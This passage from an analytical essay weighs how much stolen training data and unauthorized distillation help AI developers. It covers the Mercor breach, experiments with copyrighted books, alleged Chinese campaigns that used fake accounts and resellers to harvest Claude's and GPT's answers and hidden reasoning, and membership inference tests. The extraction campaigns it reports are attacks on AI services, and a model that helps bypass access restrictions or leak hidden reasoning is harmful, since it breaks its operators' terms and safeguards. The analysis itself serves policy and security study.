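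An AI developer's own expert labels and task environments best satisfy the first two conditions. They are made for training, so nearly all of them are usable, and the developer usually wants to keep them from competitors. They may matter because, according to Staheli, many American developers start from much the same copies of the public web, so their gains must come mainly from scale, compute and proprietary data for fine-tuning. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor was planning an office in Asia and wanted Chinese model developers as clients. A Chinese developer could then lawfully commission its own labels, though presumably it couldn't buy the ones made exclusively for OpenAI or Anthropic.

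### The Mercor breach

Mercor makes this kind of data, so the theft of its files in March 2026 is the closest public case to the kind of theft the argument is about. According to the *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that Mercor sent to affected experts, the intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to March 30 and downloaded data from them.

It is much less clear what the data contained. TechNadu's *Mercor AI Cyberattack Tied to LiteLLM Project Compromise, Lapsus$ Claims Breach* breaks down the four terabytes that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and three terabytes of files that included video interviews and passports. Three quarters of the claimed data was therefore mostly video and identity documents. Nolan equates a terabyte with about 1,000 hours of video. At a normal speaking pace, 3,000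 hours of interviews would contain some 27 million words, or about a millionth of Qwen3's training set. According to Nolan, the samples that the gang published appeared to be Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

None of this rules out a theft of valuable labels. A set of 10,000 graded expert answers might take up less than a tenth of a gigabyte, so it could be anywhere in the database or among the code, and a list of file sizes would not reveal it.

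Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, argues that rivals would certainly want the files. The alleged asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the haul included work from a substantial share of Mercor's projects, a buyer would pay a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Kannegieter concedes that it is unclear how much annotated data leaked. The low price would also make sense if the sellers knew they had mainly personal records and code.

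In June, after an investigation with outside specialists, Mercor (2026) said the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers run the work on their own platforms. It also found no evidence of fraudulent use of the experts' personal data. That finding concerns identity theft, not whether anyone trained a model on the files.

Mercor has an interest in reassuring its customers, so the customers' behaviour may be more informative than the company's statements. Meta ended its work with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor wrote that all frontier laboratories had increased their work with it in the months before the June announcement, which can only be true if Meta isn't counted as a frontier laboratory. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys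 Deeptune*, reported in July that the company was in talks to raise money at twice its valuation of the previous October. Customers who thought Mercor had lost their most valuable data would probably have been slower to give it more, although they may have had few alternatives.

There is no public evidence that any developer trained a model on the Mercor data. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed the methods behind leading models, and these may be more valuable than the training data. A scoring guide for medical answers, for instance, would reveal what a developer is trying to improve and how it measures success. A competitor could read the guide, hire its own doctors and make a similar dataset. Its model would benefit from the theft without training on a stolen file, and no test of the model could detect this.

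### What books add to a model

Researchers have not published a direct measurement of how much hacked files improve a model. They have measured the effect of copyrighted books, but this probably overstates the benefit of hacked files, because books are long, edited and varied, and most hacked files are none of these.

In the Meta case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* starts from the premise that a model's performance depends on the amount and quality of its training data. The Authors Guild quotes the court as saying that "books make for especially valuable training data". Neither statement gives a number, and the numbers the two sides relied on look contradictory.

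In experiments made public through the lawsuit, Meta's researchers replaced part of a training mixture with books from Library Genesis. Business Insider reported in 2025 that scores rose by roughly 5% on two benchmarks, one with yes-or-no questions about short passages and the other about everyday social situations. But an expert witness for Meta found that adding a single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, which Meta called no different from noise.

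Both can be right. If 100,000 books together raise a score by 5%, each contributes 0.00005% on average, less than a thousandth of the expert's limit. An experiment that adds one book can't detect an effect that small, so it can't show that the effect is zero. The expert's figure is a reasonable measure of what one author's novel contributed, but we can infer very little from it about what the pirate library contributed. The 5% figure is a better measure of the library's contribution, though two benchmarks are thin evidence for a claim about general ability, and one of them tests reading comprehension, where we would expect books to help most.

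The most careful public experiment took place in Norway, where the culture ministry wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors and the National Library had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares two 7-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch for about 256 billion tokens. One was trained on a base dataset of 40 billion words that left out publishers' copyrighted books and most of their newspapers, and the other on an extended dataset of 82 billion words that included them. The model trained with the copyrighted text scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 tasks in Norwegian, including translation, summarising and general knowledge.

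Since both models trained for equally long, the base model trained on its smaller dataset about three times over, and the other model on its larger one about twice. This difference in repetition probably doesn't explain their different results, because by the formula for repeated data in the previous section, three passes are worth about 96% as much as fresh text and two passes about 98%. The added text was probably better, or closer to what the tasks tested.

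The extended dataset had 42 billion more words than the base, but only about 26 billion of them came from publishers' copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers. The team also added more text in other languages to keep the balance between languages the same, and some of the 6.73% may come from that text.

To compare genres, the team took the finished base model and trained it further on one kind of copyrighted text at a time:

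| Added text | Change from the base model |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

These models had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, about 16% extra, so the gains are partly due to additional training. Fiction lowered the average score despite the extra training. It did make the model's writing more diverse, and de la Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked good tests of creative writing and of understanding plots. The average score may therefore miss some benefits of training on fiction.

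The part of the experiment most relevant to leading models began with Mistral 7B, which had already been trained, mainly on English. When the team trained it further on the two datasets, the difference between them almost vanished, and the team wasn't sure the remaining difference was statistically significant. Fine-tuning on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions and answers also seemed to shrink the gap between the models trained from scratch.

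de la Rosa and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model that has already seen a huge amount of text may simply gain little from more. Or Mistral's undisclosed training data may have already contained similar material, possibly including copyrighted books, in which case the experiment would understate their value. The two explanations have different implications for how much developers owe to authors. For a thief deciding whether to add another library to a well-trained model, they lead to the same disappointing result.

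### Training without pirated books

If pirated books were essential, a model trained without them should be clearly worse. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by assembling the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. It includes scientific papers, government documents, old books, code, patents and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The team left out sources whose licensing information they didn't trust, though they warn that some mislabelled text may have got through.

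To compare several datasets, researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from one dataset. The model trained on the Common Pile beat the one trained on the Pile, whose original version included Books3, on all but two benchmarks. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored highest on most benchmarks, but the Common Pile model scored highest on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge.

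The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, outperformed models of the same size and training length, including Meta's Llama 1, on more than half of the benchmarks. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2. The Authors Guild notes that Meta included pirated books in the training data for both Llama models.

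The pirated books may still have helped Llama. The Comma models came out two years later, and better training methods may have made up for weaker data. The comparison was also with models from 2023 and early 2024. The newer Qwen3 8B, which is about the same size but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat the Comma models on most benchmarks. The Common Pile is too small for a training run of that length, and even the two-trillion-token run repeated some sources as many as 16 times.

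The Comma models lagged on tests of everyday common sense, such as predicting what a person will do next in an ordinary situation. Kandpal and colleagues connect this to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sports in the training data. A developer could fill that gap by scraping the web, which requires no hacking, whereas stolen engineering files and personnel records would not help.

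### The gain compared with compute

The scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much the pirated books help. Seven million books contain about a trillion tokens, and in the previous section's example, adding that much text lowered the loss by 0.0007, about a fiftieth of the gain from ten times the compute. Books are probably better than average text, but nothing in the experiments suggests they are fifty times better. For the 230 billion tokens in the generous reading of the Mercor claim, the expected reduction in loss is about 0.00016.

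The Norwegian results allow a comparison that doesn't depend on the scaling law. The model built on Mistral 7B without the copyrighted dataset ranked above the model trained from scratch with it on six of nine groups of skills. On most skills, then, the team gained more from starting with a free model that another company had already trained than from 26 billion words of professionally edited Norwegian. This was true even though copyrighted books should matter more in Norwegian, which has relatively little text online, than in English.

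This reasoning doesn't extend to expert labels. Mercor alone pays its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or over $500 million a year, and its customers could have spent that money on chips. They presumably believe that the last million dollars of labels helps them at least as much as another million dollars of compute would. If so, a thief who obtained a large and recent collection of labels would gain something comparable to a large amount of compute.

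The gain would still be smaller than the labels' original cost suggests, because another developer commissioned them to fix its own model's weaknesses. The labels also lose value as models improve, since a task hard enough to be instructive now may be too easy months later. Even so, the argument that stolen data improves frontier models is strongest for this kind of data, and much weaker for the large stores of personal and corporate records that people usually have in mind.

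### Weapons, biology and surveillance

Unlike a frontier model, a narrow system could easily meet all four conditions. A program that identifies submarines from recorded sound, or predicts when a turbine blade will crack, needs very little compute compared with a frontier model, and trillions of words of web text are not much use to it. The recordings and test results it needs may exist in only a few places, and their owners won't sell them to a foreign military.

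Lin is more persuasive when he argues that stolen engineering files, test data and software from defence companies shorten Chinese development and reduce uncertainty about what will work. Training a model on the stolen material is only one way this can happen, and often not the main one, since an engineer can use a blueprint directly. Test data is better suited to training. A thousand records of how a component failed under stress could be enough to build a helpful model, and a developer without them would have to break a thousand components to collect the same data.

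Drug companies keep the results of many failed experiments private, and the published literature favours successes. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic needs data on both, so a stolen archive of failures might improve it considerably, even if the archive were far too small to affect a general chatbot.

For surveillance, stolen data is valuable largely because records can be linked. Lin describes how an intelligence service could combine locations, contacts, travel, health and financial trouble to choose people to recruit or blackmail. Most of this is searching and matching, which needs no new model. Training a model might help where the thief has labels. The stolen personnel files, for example, identify millions of people who applied for security clearances, and a model could learn which patterns of travel and contacts distinguish them from everyone else. Stolen data would add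 less to more general abilities, such as recognising faces or tracking vehicles. Staheli points out that Chinese developers already have access to huge domestic collections of video, biometric and location data, under looser privacy rules than American companies face.

*Messier than Oil*, a 2020 brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, urges caution about military claims of this sort as well. It objects to treating data as a single resource, like oil, that one country has more of than another. A military needs the right data for a particular system, in a form it can use. This objection is weaker for language models, which do learn from a broad mixture of text, but it is still a good one for narrow systems. A billion stolen medical records would not help train a missile to tell a tank from a lorry under snow, and a stolen library of radar signals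 loses much of its value once the other side changes its radar.

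## What training on a rival model's answers adds

American companies and agencies have been far more specific about answers taken from rival models than about hacked files. They have named the developers, counted the exchanges and in some cases listed the models that the answers supposedly trained. But they haven't published a measurement of how much the answers improved those models.

### How distillation works

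In its original 2015 sense, distillation trains a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that outsiders can't do this with the leading American models, because the developers don't give users the full set of probabilities. Instead, the student trains on the teacher's written answers. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and worked on Olmo 3, thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this.

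To train on a rival model's answers, a developer first needs prompts to send it. Anthropic described one that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete reasoning. It looked harmless, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting prompts is now often the hardest part, especially prompts that come with a task environment where the student model can practise later.

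The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accused companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The companies especially wanted the teacher's reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers. American developers mostly hide this reasoning and show users a summary, but the companies allegedly manipulated the models into reproducing it in readable form.

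The developer filters out bad answers and uses the rest for supervised fine-tuning, which gives the student the teacher's habits as well as its methods. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models have said that they are Claude.

The teacher's answers are much less useful in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and it may almost never produce a solution like the teacher's. Generating the student's attempts also takes most of the computation, according to Interconnects, so a developer can't avoid that computation by collecting the teacher's answers.

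The teacher can still grade the student's attempts, which matters for work that a simple program can't check. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of moving a large codebase to another programming language without breaking any features. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader. Lambert doubts that such grading helps much, because grading by models is messy and using the most expensive ones throughout a training run would cost too much.

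### Why a teacher's answer can be worth more than found text

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into smaller models took around 4 billion tokens, a nine-thousandth of Qwen3's training set. Under the corrected scaling law, adding that much average text to the training data of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would lower its loss by about 0.000003, too small a change to notice.

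A textbook or web page usually gives a finished proof without the failed attempts, the checking and the decision to try something else. The teacher's reasoning record includes these steps, so the student can learn how to reach an answer. The developer also chooses the questions, so it can devote nearly all the tokens to a skill the student lacks, and it can discard answers that fail a check.

The teacher's developer has also already done the work that makes the answers good, by paying experts, building task environments and running reinforcement learning until the model found methods that worked. The student can imitate those methods without repeating the search. Training a 32-billion-parameter student once on 4 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations by the 6 × N × D rule, less than a thousandth of what it took to pretrain Olmo 3, a model of the same size.

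Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that American developers do much the same when they buy expert labels from companies such as Mercor, except that they distil from humans. Chinese developers could hire experts too, but Millidge suspects they prefer models because models are vastly cheaper and give much of the same quality. Zyphra also distils from models, for the same reason. Harvested answers are therefore mainly a substitute for expert labels, the kind of data that seemed most worth stealing in the previous section.

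The value of a rival's answers depends on the student model, though. A student learns little from solutions to problems it can already solve. Interconnects adds that researchers have often seen a particular teacher make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

### The alleged campaigns

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations in February 2026, against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. According to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese developers, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a much larger figure for one Alibaba operation.

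| Accused developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic disclosed it | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding as an agent, tool use |
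| Alibaba, April to June | Nearly 29 million | June 2026 | Not specified |
| Alibaba, one named operation | 151 million | September 2026 | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could overstate the total. Some developers apparently also fed Claude conversations between their customers and their own models, or bought transcripts from resellers. That would partly solve the problem of finding realistic prompts.

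The MiniMax case is the most informative about how developers use the answers, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

The numbers OpenAI has published for its case are much smaller. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an effort to extract hidden reasoning that began in early July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that it peaked on July 24 and 25 at 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI said it had stopped the operation. The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded. It blamed a "core cluster" of the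 activity on people working for Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, gave no technical evidence.

The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on September 9. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is legitimate in itself. They object to the fake accounts and the breach of terms, and calling distillation neutral doesn't answer that objection.

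### From exchanges to tokens

An exchange could be a one-line question or a long coding session, so the counts above are a poor measure of the amount of training data. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the combined total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI assumes fewer tokens per exchange and suggests that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, the MiniMax total would be 13 billion.

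Even that would be about twice the size of R1's entire supervised dataset, which CNAS, citing Epoch AI, puts at 6.4 billion tokens. Olmo 3's had 20 billion, and Lambert thinks increasing it tenfold would be very reasonable. So MiniMax probably had enough material to improve its post-training under either estimate. But token counts may overstate how much of the material was new. A coding agent typically sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the same text can appear in dozens of exchanges.

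DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges looks unimportant by comparison, and Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on the company's next model. This is a little less certain because, at his own rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the quantity that was enough to distil R1. But some of the exchanges were for grading or for rewriting sensitive answers, which would usually take far fewer tokens than solving a hard problem.

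### How much the answers help

The US agencies make the strongest claim. They call distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy, and say it considerably shortens development and lowers the cost of training a leading model. They also say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the harvested data.

They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is decent evidence that the companies wanted the answers, but not that the answers produced most of their models' ability. CNAS argues more convincingly that these companies are competent and face fierce competition, so they probably wouldn't keep paying for something that didn't work. It also points out that China's industry for expert labels and task environments is relatively undeveloped, so developers may depend on American models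 for this kind of data. This makes it likely that distillation is worth the cost. But harvesting answers through shared subscriptions is cheap, so even a modest gain would justify it.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the gain as an equivalent amount of computing. Part of its evidence comes from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 into which DeepSeek distilled R1. DeepSeek owned R1, so this distillation was authorized. The AIME and MATH benchmarks consist of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions with four possible answers.

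| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student keeps 86% of the teacher's score on MATH but scores only nine points above guessing on GPQA. Methods for solving a familiar kind of problem seem to fit into a small model much more easily than broad scientific knowledge does. Epoch AI found that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute when judged by GPQA, and hundreds of times or more when judged by MATH. Choosing a favorable benchmark can therefore make distillation look decisive.

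Epoch AI used other cases to estimate the effect on general ability. Olmo 3, whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI's small models also perform fairly close to the larger ones they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's "weak guess" is that distillation makes up for a several-fold disadvantage in compute but not a tenfold one. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.AI) combined.

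The estimate rests on comparisons that measure different things, since Olmo 3 saved tokens and GPT-5-mini saved parameters.

### Seeding and climbing

Lambert and Millidge both think people overrate distillation. In their view, the teacher model's answers give the student model a starting point, but most of the student's capability then comes from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs a student that sometimes succeeds, so even a small head start from a teacher's solutions can matter. If a student makes 64 attempts at each task and each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or 0.6%, so the student learns nothing from almost all of its tasks. If training on the teacher's solutions raises the chance per attempt to 1%, at least one attempt succeeds on 47% of tasks. The student still fails 99% of its attempts, but reinforcement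 learning can now improve it.

Millidge replies that developers are rarely stuck at this point. They can have the model make many attempts, fine-tune it on the few successes and repeat, though this takes more compute. DeepSeek also trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, directly from a pretrained model. It learned to reason, though it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly. Millidge thinks the harder problems, which developers have to solve themselves, are building varied task environments and checkers that the model can't fool.

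Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer moves into a new field. He gives the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. A developer could collect some physics prompts, get answers from a leading model and use them for its first round of fine-tuning, but it would still need a long process of filtering, retraining and reinforcement learning. He argues that distillation has contributed a smaller share of final performance as developers have put more compute into that later process.

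The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a model can owe most of its final score to reinforcement learning and still have reached that score months earlier with a teacher's help. Harvesting answers also saves compute, because the teacher's developer runs the chips that generate the data. The Olmo 3 team used millions of chip-hours to make synthetic data, and a company short of chips could get similar data through a rival's service. But the word "core" suggests that the companies couldn't build competitive models without answers from American models, and nothing the agencies published supports that.

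Stolen answers may not be very useful even if distillation is. Lambert reports that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model, and that teams building open reasoning datasets have struggled to benefit from the strongest models. Developers can also now choose among several strong models whose weights anyone can download. The gain from theft is only how much more a student model learns from Claude than it would from the best teacher its developer could lawfully use.

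### Two problems with the dates

The agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3 as a teacher model, given the timing. He was responding to another commentator, not to the agencies.

Neither gives the dates on which Moonshot collected the data or finished each stage of training. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the answers too late for them to make much difference to Kimi K3. MiniMax's quick change of target shows that a company can start harvesting from a new model within a day, but it would still need time to filter the answers, fine-tune on them and repeat the reinforcement learning. The agencies may have secret evidence about what happened inside Moonshot, but the public evidence that Fable 5 contributed much to Kimi K3 is weak.

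The list of teachers for DeepSeek has a clearer problem. The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts, and several of the teachers didn't exist yet. DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, so the release dates recorded by Epoch AI allow a check:

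| Alleged teacher | Released | Could have taught R1 of January 2025 | Could have taught R1 of May 2025 | Could have taught V3.2 of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
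| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No | Yes |

Most of the claim could be correct if "V3" includes later versions such as V3.2. The dates are still wrong, because DeepSeek can't have harvested answers by mid-2025 from models that came out in August and September. The simplest explanation is that the agencies merged several campaigns into one list and described the period carelessly.

This matters because the January 2025 version of R1 is the one that alarmed Washington. The case that it learned from American models depends on other evidence. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect answers. These reports make some distillation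 quite likely, but they don't show how much it improved R1.

### The same student with and without a teacher

The obvious way to measure the effect of a rival model's answers is to train the same model twice, once with the answers and once without, keeping everything else the same. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this for the accused companies because they would need the developer's unfinished model, its private training data and the harvested answers. A full-scale run would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. To measure the value of theft in particular, they would need a third run using answers from a model that could lawfully be used for training.

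DeepSeek published a small experiment of roughly this kind in its original R1 paper. Its researchers trained one copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher, and another copy only on R1's answers.

| Training of the 32B student | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
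| R1's answers, no reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Imitating the teacher worked better than reinforcement learning on all three tests, by a wide margin on AIME. This is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning makes a teacher unnecessary, at least for a model of this size. But developers now use much more reinforcement learning than this, and they use it after distillation rather than instead of it. The copy trained without a teacher may also have learned from other AI models indirectly, since its pretraining data could have included AI-written solutions from the web.

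A newer experiment combines the two stages. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) includes a test of whether hiding a model's reasoning protects its abilities. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), OpenAI had a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra do programming and defensive security tasks. It then trained two copies of one student model, one on the reasoning summaries that users can see and the other on the full reasoning. Both copies then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are from two tests of cybersecurity skill, with the largest token allowance per attempt.

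| | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. On SEC-bench Pro, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points, to 30.6%, while training on the full reasoning instead of summaries added 8 to 12 points. That fits Lambert and Millidge's view. But the better start still mattered after reinforcement learning. On ExploitBench, the advantage of the full reasoning grew from 6.4 points to 9.8.

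The advantage also depended on how many tokens the students could use for reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, while the other scored 13.6%. Because both students learned from the same teacher, the test measures only what hidden reasoning adds to a visible summary, not how a student with no teacher would have done.

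### The gap between open and closed models

Most of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how well those companies are keeping up. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

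Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored 148.2 on the index against GPT-5's 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5's training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the estimate by Ho and colleagues discussed earlier, the time between the two releases accounts for a factor of about 2.3, which leaves a factor of about five to explain.

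Distillation could account for much of that factor, which would fit Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving. But good engineering could also account for it, as could training data aimed at the benchmarks in the index. CNAS faces the same difficulty when it compares skills. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which could be because their developers distilled those skills or because they concentrated on the most profitable ones.

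New defences against extraction may provide a better test. In October 2026 Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning extracted through its service to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level, according to 日本時事新聞. OpenAI reported that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra as first released, but only 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If these defences hold outside the companies' own tests and harvested reasoning is the core of the Chinese developers' strategy, the Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. If the gap instead stays at around four months, the developers either didn't need the reasoning or found another model to train on.

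## Membership inference on a single text

The American accusations of distillation rest mostly on account records and request logs. An owner whose files were stolen from a hacked server or shared through a pirate library rarely has a record of who trained on them. But the owner has a copy of the text and may have access to one of the suspected developer's models. Membership inference is an attempt to work out from these alone whether the model was trained on the text.

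### Two possible worlds

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, describe the task as telling two cases apart. A developer collects a dataset that contains the text *x*, then tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model on the whole dataset or to delete *x* and train on the rest. The tester gets the finished model and has to work out whether *x* was deleted. Both cases are realistic, because a crawler can miss a page and a copyright filter can delete one.

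The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted *x*. A test computes a number *T* from the model and the text, such as the loss, and accuses the developer if *T* falls within a range *S* that the tester chose beforehand. Its two rates are:

false positive rate = Pr[*T* is in *S*, if the model trained without *x*]

true positive rate = Pr[*T* is in *S*, if the model trained with *x*]

Both probabilities are taken over repeated training runs. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on the same dataset give slightly different models. The false positive rate is therefore the share of models the test would wrongly flag, out of all those a developer might have trained without *x*. The main argument against using these tests as proof depends on this definition.

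### From raw loss to a reference model

The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. This works badly because some texts are easier to predict than others. A standard software licence has a low loss in almost any model, and a list of serial numbers has a high loss even in a model that trained on it once.

Better tests try to correct for difficulty. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, give the formulas for the common ones. One divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program:

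score = loss on *x* / compressed size of *x*

Repetitive text compresses well and tends to have a low loss, so the division partly cancels the effect of repetition. But it doesn't correct for famous quotations, which compress poorly and still have a low loss in most models.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the *k*% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and a model gives eight of them a probability of 0.5 and the other two, a surname and a house number, a probability of 0.01. The ordinary loss is 1.48, and the Min-20% score is 4.61. If training on the sentence raises the probability of each rare token to 0.05, the ordinary loss falls by 0.32 while the Min-20% score falls by 1.61. The larger change is easier to notice, but the tester still doesn't know what the score would have been if the model hadn't been trained on the sentence.

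A reference model gives an estimate of that:

score = loss on *x* under the suspect model − loss on *x* under the reference model

If the suspect model's loss on *x* is 2.1 and a similar reference model's is 2.4, the suspect model predicts the text better than its difficulty alone would suggest. The ideal reference is identical to the suspect model except that it trained without *x*. Duan and colleagues tried several existing models as references and found that most worked poorly. Developers collect their data from the same web, so a reference model may well have trained on *x* too.

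### The likelihood-ratio attack

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, in 2022. (Security researchers call these tests attacks because someone could use them to learn, say, that a patient's record was in a medical dataset.) LiRA uses many reference models instead of one. The tester gathers a pool of data that includes *x* and resembles the suspect model's training data. Each reference model is trained on a different random half of the pool, so about half of the models train on *x*.

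The tester then records every reference model's score on *x* and fits one bell curve to the models that trained with *x* and another to those that trained without it. The result is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the suspect model's own score, *s*:

Λ(*x*) = N(*s*; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(*s*; μ_out, σ_out²)

N(*s*; μ, σ²) is the height at *s* of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The score *s* can be the loss. For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, LiRA uses log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct category, because this quantity follows a bell curve more closely (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*).

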